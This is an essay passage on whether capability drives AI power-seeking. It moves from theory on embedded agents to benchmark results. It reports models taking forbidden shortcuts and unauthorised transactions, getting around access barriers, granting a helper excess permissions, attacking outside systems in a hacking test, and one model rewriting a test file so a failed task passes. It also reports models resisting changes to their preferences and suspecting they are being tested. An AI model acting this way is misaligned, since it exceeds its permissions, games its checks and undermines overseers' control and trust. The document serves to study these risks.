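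Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells with a particular pattern, its "heart", somewhere inside. Its utility is 1 for every step the heart survives. Small moving patterns called gliders may drift in from outside and destroy the heart, so the best initial program may have to detect them and get out of the way. The agent can leave its original square or spread across the grid, so after the first few steps there may be no clear boundary between it and its surroundings.

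In this setting, the initial program is both a policy and part of the world's initial state, so scoring the program means scoring a state, as POWER does. If the state already contains the code that will produce every later action, there is only one policy to consider, and POWER becomes the average, over goals, of what that code would achieve. This is the variant of POWER for limited agents, except that the agent's skill is now stored in the state.

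The table applies this to the fork. The rewards are independent and uniform, and the agent can read them from the start.

| Code in the agent's computer | Start | Hub | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the best ending within reach | 4/5 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Goes left at the start and to A at the hub | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Replacing the poor code with the good code at the hub raises the score from 1/2 to 3/4. An agent with good code also scores 1/4 more at the hub than at L. Both comparisons are between two states of the same world, so an agent that rewrote its own code to choose better would be seeking power in the same sense as one that moved right. The two advantages also depend on each other, since good code doesn't raise the score at L and being at the hub doesn't raise the score of an agent with poor code.

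Here, extra memory, a faster processor and a better algorithm are all ways of arranging the agent's surroundings, and anyone who can alter the surroundings can add or remove them. The forum reply's distinction between money, which belongs to the environment, and reasoning, which belongs to the agent, therefore doesn't apply.

An embedded agent could therefore have reasons to seek power that AIXI lacks. It might predict that its operators were about to replace its code, or that more hardware would let it plan better, and act on that prediction. Orseau and Ring note that AIXI cannot make such predictions even in principle. An agent that can't represent a change to its own code has no reason to prevent one or bring one about. They also warn that an agent may take very large risks if it doesn't recognise that something could alter its computer or memory. AIXI is therefore a poor guide to how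 a capable real system would treat its own hardware, and relying on it could make such a system seem either more or less dangerous than it is.

AIXI also assumes that its choice of policy is independent of the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that this assumption fails when the environment contains other agents that may be running similar policies. Suppose two copies of a program each choose between going left and going right to a shared hub. Going left gives a reward of 0.5. The hub gives 0.75 to a copy that arrives alone and 0.3 to each if both arrive. A program that treats the other copy's choice as an independent coin toss expects 0.525 from going right, so it goes right. The other copy does the same, and each gets 0.3. If the program took into account that its copy would make the same choice, it would go left and get 0.5. The copies have the same options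 and rewards in both cases, but whether they compete for the hub depends on how they model each other.

The most direct way to embed AIXI is to have it predict its own actions and its observations as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI and prove that it can fail in a very simple environment, where each observation repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, it never settles on the right prediction. No computer program could generate such a sequence, so an adversary would have to choose it. Joint AIXI might never produce one itself, so Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would behave well in ordinary environments. Rescaling its probabilities so that they add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment, but whether this works for environments that involve chance is an open problem.

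Wyeth and Hutter are also unconvinced that Orseau and Ring's most extreme model is a useful theory of intelligence. They think that it seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but that it assumes very little about the agent. They prefer reflective AIXI, a model from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. It uses a theoretical device called a reflective oracle, which lets an agent reason about environments that contain agents as powerful as itself. However, reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how it would treat the possibility of improving itself. An embedded agent's intelligence and power are hardest to tell apart when it can improve itself.

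## Capability and power-seeking in trained models

Nobody can build AIXI, but researchers can test language models, the trained neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT. To find out whether capability and power-seeking rise together, they need to score the same models on both. Even a clear correlation would not establish the cause, because when developers make a model more capable, they usually also change how they train it to behave.

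### What the scores stand for

Capability scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and LMArena ranks models by which of two answers people prefer. Like Υ, these scores combine one policy's results on many tasks, but people picked the tasks and the scores don't give simpler ones more weight. Most of the tasks end with the model's answer, so the model has no options to gain or lose along the way.

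The measures of power-seeking are rougher. Researchers who test language models generally count answers or actions they have classed as power-seeking, such as taking credits from another team's budget, rather than calculating POWER. A drive toward power is also a tendency across goals, but these tests usually give a model one goal per scenario.

A model's behavior can differ from its answers about what is allowed. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models whether the rules of various scenarios allowed them to use a harmful tool. On average, the models answered "no" in over 99% of cases. When they had to act in those scenarios under pressure, they used the tool in 10.5% to 79.0% of cases, depending on the model.

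*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports a closer match, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across 15 models between stated harmful intentions and the harmfulness of output. However, some of these models had been made harmful by extra training, and large differences in harmfulness between models make a high correlation easier to get.

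### Preferences about power

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. From these choices, they estimated how much each model valued each outcome. They also scored the outcomes by how much power each would give an AI and calculated how closely the two sets of numbers agreed.

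Most models moderately favoured outcomes that gave them power without coercion, and this preference neither rose nor fell with MMLU scores. Preference for coercive power, the kind that requires physical force, fell as MMLU scores rose, although a few high-scoring models still favoured it.

The choices had no consequences, so nothing in the task rewarded gaining power. Developers also train models to reject violence, and more capable models may have learned to do this better, so the result doesn't show that capability by itself reduces the appeal of coercion.

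The same study tested whether models value means for the sake of ends, which the argument from intelligence to power-seeking assumes. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two endings. One starting state might lead to the good ending 70% of the time and the other only 20%. The more capable a model was, the more closely its preferences matched those of an agent that values a starting state for where it leads. This supports the assumption, but only for a known goal, because the better starting state made one ending more likely, whereas the hub in the fork keeps several endings available.

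More capable models were also less willing to have their preferences reversed in future, which resembles Gallow's result that an agent with random desires is biased toward keeping them. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that today's models resist such changes in practice.

### One model at different stages of training

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (Yufei He and colleagues, 2025) examines whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks on themes such as avoiding shutdown, hacking and self-copying. A second language model classifies each answer by whether it contains instrumental reasoning.

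Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave this test to 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies saved throughout its training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then to prefer better answers to worse ones. Reinforcement learning came last, with rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

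| Stage of training | Answers with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% |
| After learning preferences | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The final version had the lowest rate, whereas it would be expected to have the highest if reinforcement learning steadily strengthened instrumental reasoning. In a larger version of the model, with 32 billion parameters, the rate also fell overall, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

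The training rewarded correct answers, not harmless ones, so training against power-seeking is not the obvious explanation for the fall. Later versions may instead have run out of tokens before settling on a plan, because the researchers cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens and this kind of training often makes a model reason at greater length. The judging was also uncertain, since a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at step 200, though on 88% for the final version.

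Training stage is also only a loose substitute for capability scores. The study follows one model as its training continues, and the model's answers are text about imagined situations. Whether a model mentions copying itself may not match whether it can do so.

### Games with power in them

The best-known early test of behaviour was MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that Pan and colleagues released in 2023. The agent picks each action from a menu. According to *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), the benchmark measures an agent's power through physical energy, money, effects on others' well-being and social influence, added up over all the scenes it plays.

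The main result, as *AI Deception* (2023) summarises it, is that agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical restraints best achieved the games' goals and also behaved unethically most often. GPT-4 also showed a sharp trade-off between achieving goals and behaving ethically.

The games make capability and power-seeking hard to separate, so they give less direct evidence that the two go together than they appear to. If a story rewards an agent for becoming rich or influential, a skilled player has to gain power to score well. An agent that stays in the game longer also passes through more scenes, so its power-seeking total may rise because it plays well. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, a later study that used ten of the games, steers agents' choices as they play, which may change their behaviour without changing the skills they learned.

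### Separating ability from tendency

Newer tests are designed to make the power-seeking option easy to take but unnecessary or forbidden. In PropensityBench, each of 979 scenarios offers a safe tool and a harmful one for completing the same task. The harmful tool needs no input, so using it takes almost no skill. But the safe tool always returns an error, and the model receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages. Sehwag and colleagues count a model as failing if it ever uses the harmful tool.

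The correlation between the models' LMArena scores and their safety was about 0.10. With only 12 models, this is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 79.0% of cases, slightly more often than Qwen 3 8B, a far smaller model, which failed in 75.2%. OpenAI's o3 failed in 10.5%.

Many of the scenarios concern biology, chemistry or hacking and have little to do with power. The most relevant category covers acquiring resources, self-copying and dominating other agents. Failure rates in that category ranged from 8.8% for o3 to 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one version of the pressure messages, the sender offers the model more influence and authority, so the task itself rewards gaining power.

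Safety training probably explains some of the low scores. Giving the harmful tools innocent-sounding names raised o4-mini's failure rate from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the instructions still described the harm explicitly. The model had therefore been avoiding the tools partly because of their alarming names.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) recorded separately whether a model completed a task and whether it took a forbidden or unneeded shortcut. The study tested ten models on seven office and computing tasks, each in eight versions, for a total of 1,680 trials. In one task, a team's cloud budget is running out, and the model can request an extension or take credits from another team without approval.

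Models took shortcuts in 86 trials, or 5.1% of the total. When the official route was open, they completed 98.9% of tasks, so differences in basic competence explain little of the variation between models. Gemini 3 Flash took shortcuts in 17.3% of its trials and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. The other six models each took shortcuts in at most 6.5% of their trials. These differences appear to be related more to how developers trained their models than to how capable the models are, although ten models are too few to establish a difference between developers.

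The versions of each task show what prompted the shortcuts:

- Blocking the official route raised the rate from 4 in 210 trials to 37 in 210.
- Saying that success was critical made no difference.
- When the rules permitted the shortcut, making it useless for the task lowered the rate by 7.6 percentage points.

Models therefore took shortcuts more often when these served the task, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. But most models usually stopped when the official route was blocked, even though a shortcut would have been useful. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, a reminder of the policy reduced shortcuts from 13 of 18 trials to 4 of 18, although the models were still just as able to take them.

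The blocked version of the budget task also exposes a problem with capability scores. GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team without authorisation, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. A benchmark that counts only finished tasks would score GLM-5.1 higher, and so would Υ if the environment rewarded only finishing the task.

### When inability looks like restraint

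Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, gave seven models control of a Linux computer and a total of 2,800 maintenance tasks. The models didn't need extra power to finish the tasks, but it could help. A language model flagged suspicious actions, and people checked the flagged cases and a sample of the rest. Azarm and colleagues also report task completion for five of the models, so it can be compared with suspicious actions for those five.

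| Model | Tasks completed, by test condition | Power-seeking after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75–81% | 1.03% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57–75% | 1.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42–44% | 0.78% |
| Grok-4 Fast | 31–43% | 0.00% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20–38% | 0.28% |

The models rank in a similar order in both columns, with a rank correlation of 0.8. But each model did only 400 tasks, so the highest rate in the table comes from about six cases, and a few more or fewer could change the order.

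Grok-4 Fast had a clean record partly because it typically abandoned difficult tasks after four or five turns, before the point at which other models began to misbehave. Across all seven models, the rate of flagged power-seeking was 1.0% on tasks that took at most five turns and 8.7% on tasks that took 16 to 20. Models that quit early and models that finish quickly both avoid the situations in which power-seeking is most common, so power-seeking may not consistently rise or fall with capability.

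Inability can also look like power-seeking. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest corrected rate, at 5.56%. After finishing a task, it often started the next one on the list without being told to, guessing from the name what the task required. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of its flagged actions to this kind of confusion.

Misbehaviour can inflate the capability score too. GPT-5.2 once wrote its own test file so that a failed task would pass. It completed the most tasks in the condition where it cheated most, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra completions came from harder work or from cheating.

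### Successive models from the same developer

Comparing models from one developer removes some differences between companies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, compares Astra with the three GPT-5.6 models. The tests place each model in workplace software and give it ambiguous instructions, many opportunities to overstep, and always a safe way to finish. The table adds scores from HealthBench Professional, which tests how well models help doctors, as a narrow measure of capability.

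| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 55.7 | 57.7 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| Unauthorised transactions | 33.5% | 24.6% | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Weakening security | 7.3% | 4.7% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions when told to ask first | 5.3% | 4.6% | 7.4% | 4.3% |

Among the GPT-5.6 models, the most capable, Sol, made the most unauthorised transactions. In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted its record score on a coding test and its tendency to override users' restrictions. Astra is more capable than Sol, scoring 72.6% to Sol's 65.7% on a test of computer use, according to OpenAI, but it made unauthorised transactions far less often. Instructions to ask before consequential actions reduced Sol's rate from 38.0% to 7.4%, almost as low as Astra's rate without them.

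Training is the most likely reason for Astra's improvement. OpenAI trained it to take care with consequential actions and penalised unauthorised ones. The improvement also appeared in tests that OpenAI built after training. In one, models encounter a barrier such as an access-denied message. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of trials, and Astra did so in 19%.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with both models. Serious violations fell from 73 for Sol to 34 for Astra, but Astra searched for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, more often. In one case, an employee asked for a helper that would run every hour to fix failing code checks, and Astra gave it every available permission and let it act without approval. This is close to what Turner and colleagues mean by seeking POWER, since the extra permissions would help with many tasks besides the assigned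 one.

In 9.6% of these replays, Astra's reasoning included a mention that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Serious violations fell by about as much when OpenAI excluded such cases, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

Astra behaved worse when the task involved breaking into computers. The UK's AI Security Institute gave it very difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, it attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 trials, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the rules more explicitly forbade internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 trials. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its choices.

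Anthropic has also described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The released version took no shortcuts in 168 trials of office and computing tasks, but the tasks differed as well as the versions. A hacking test, unlike a budgeting task, rewards a model for gaining access.
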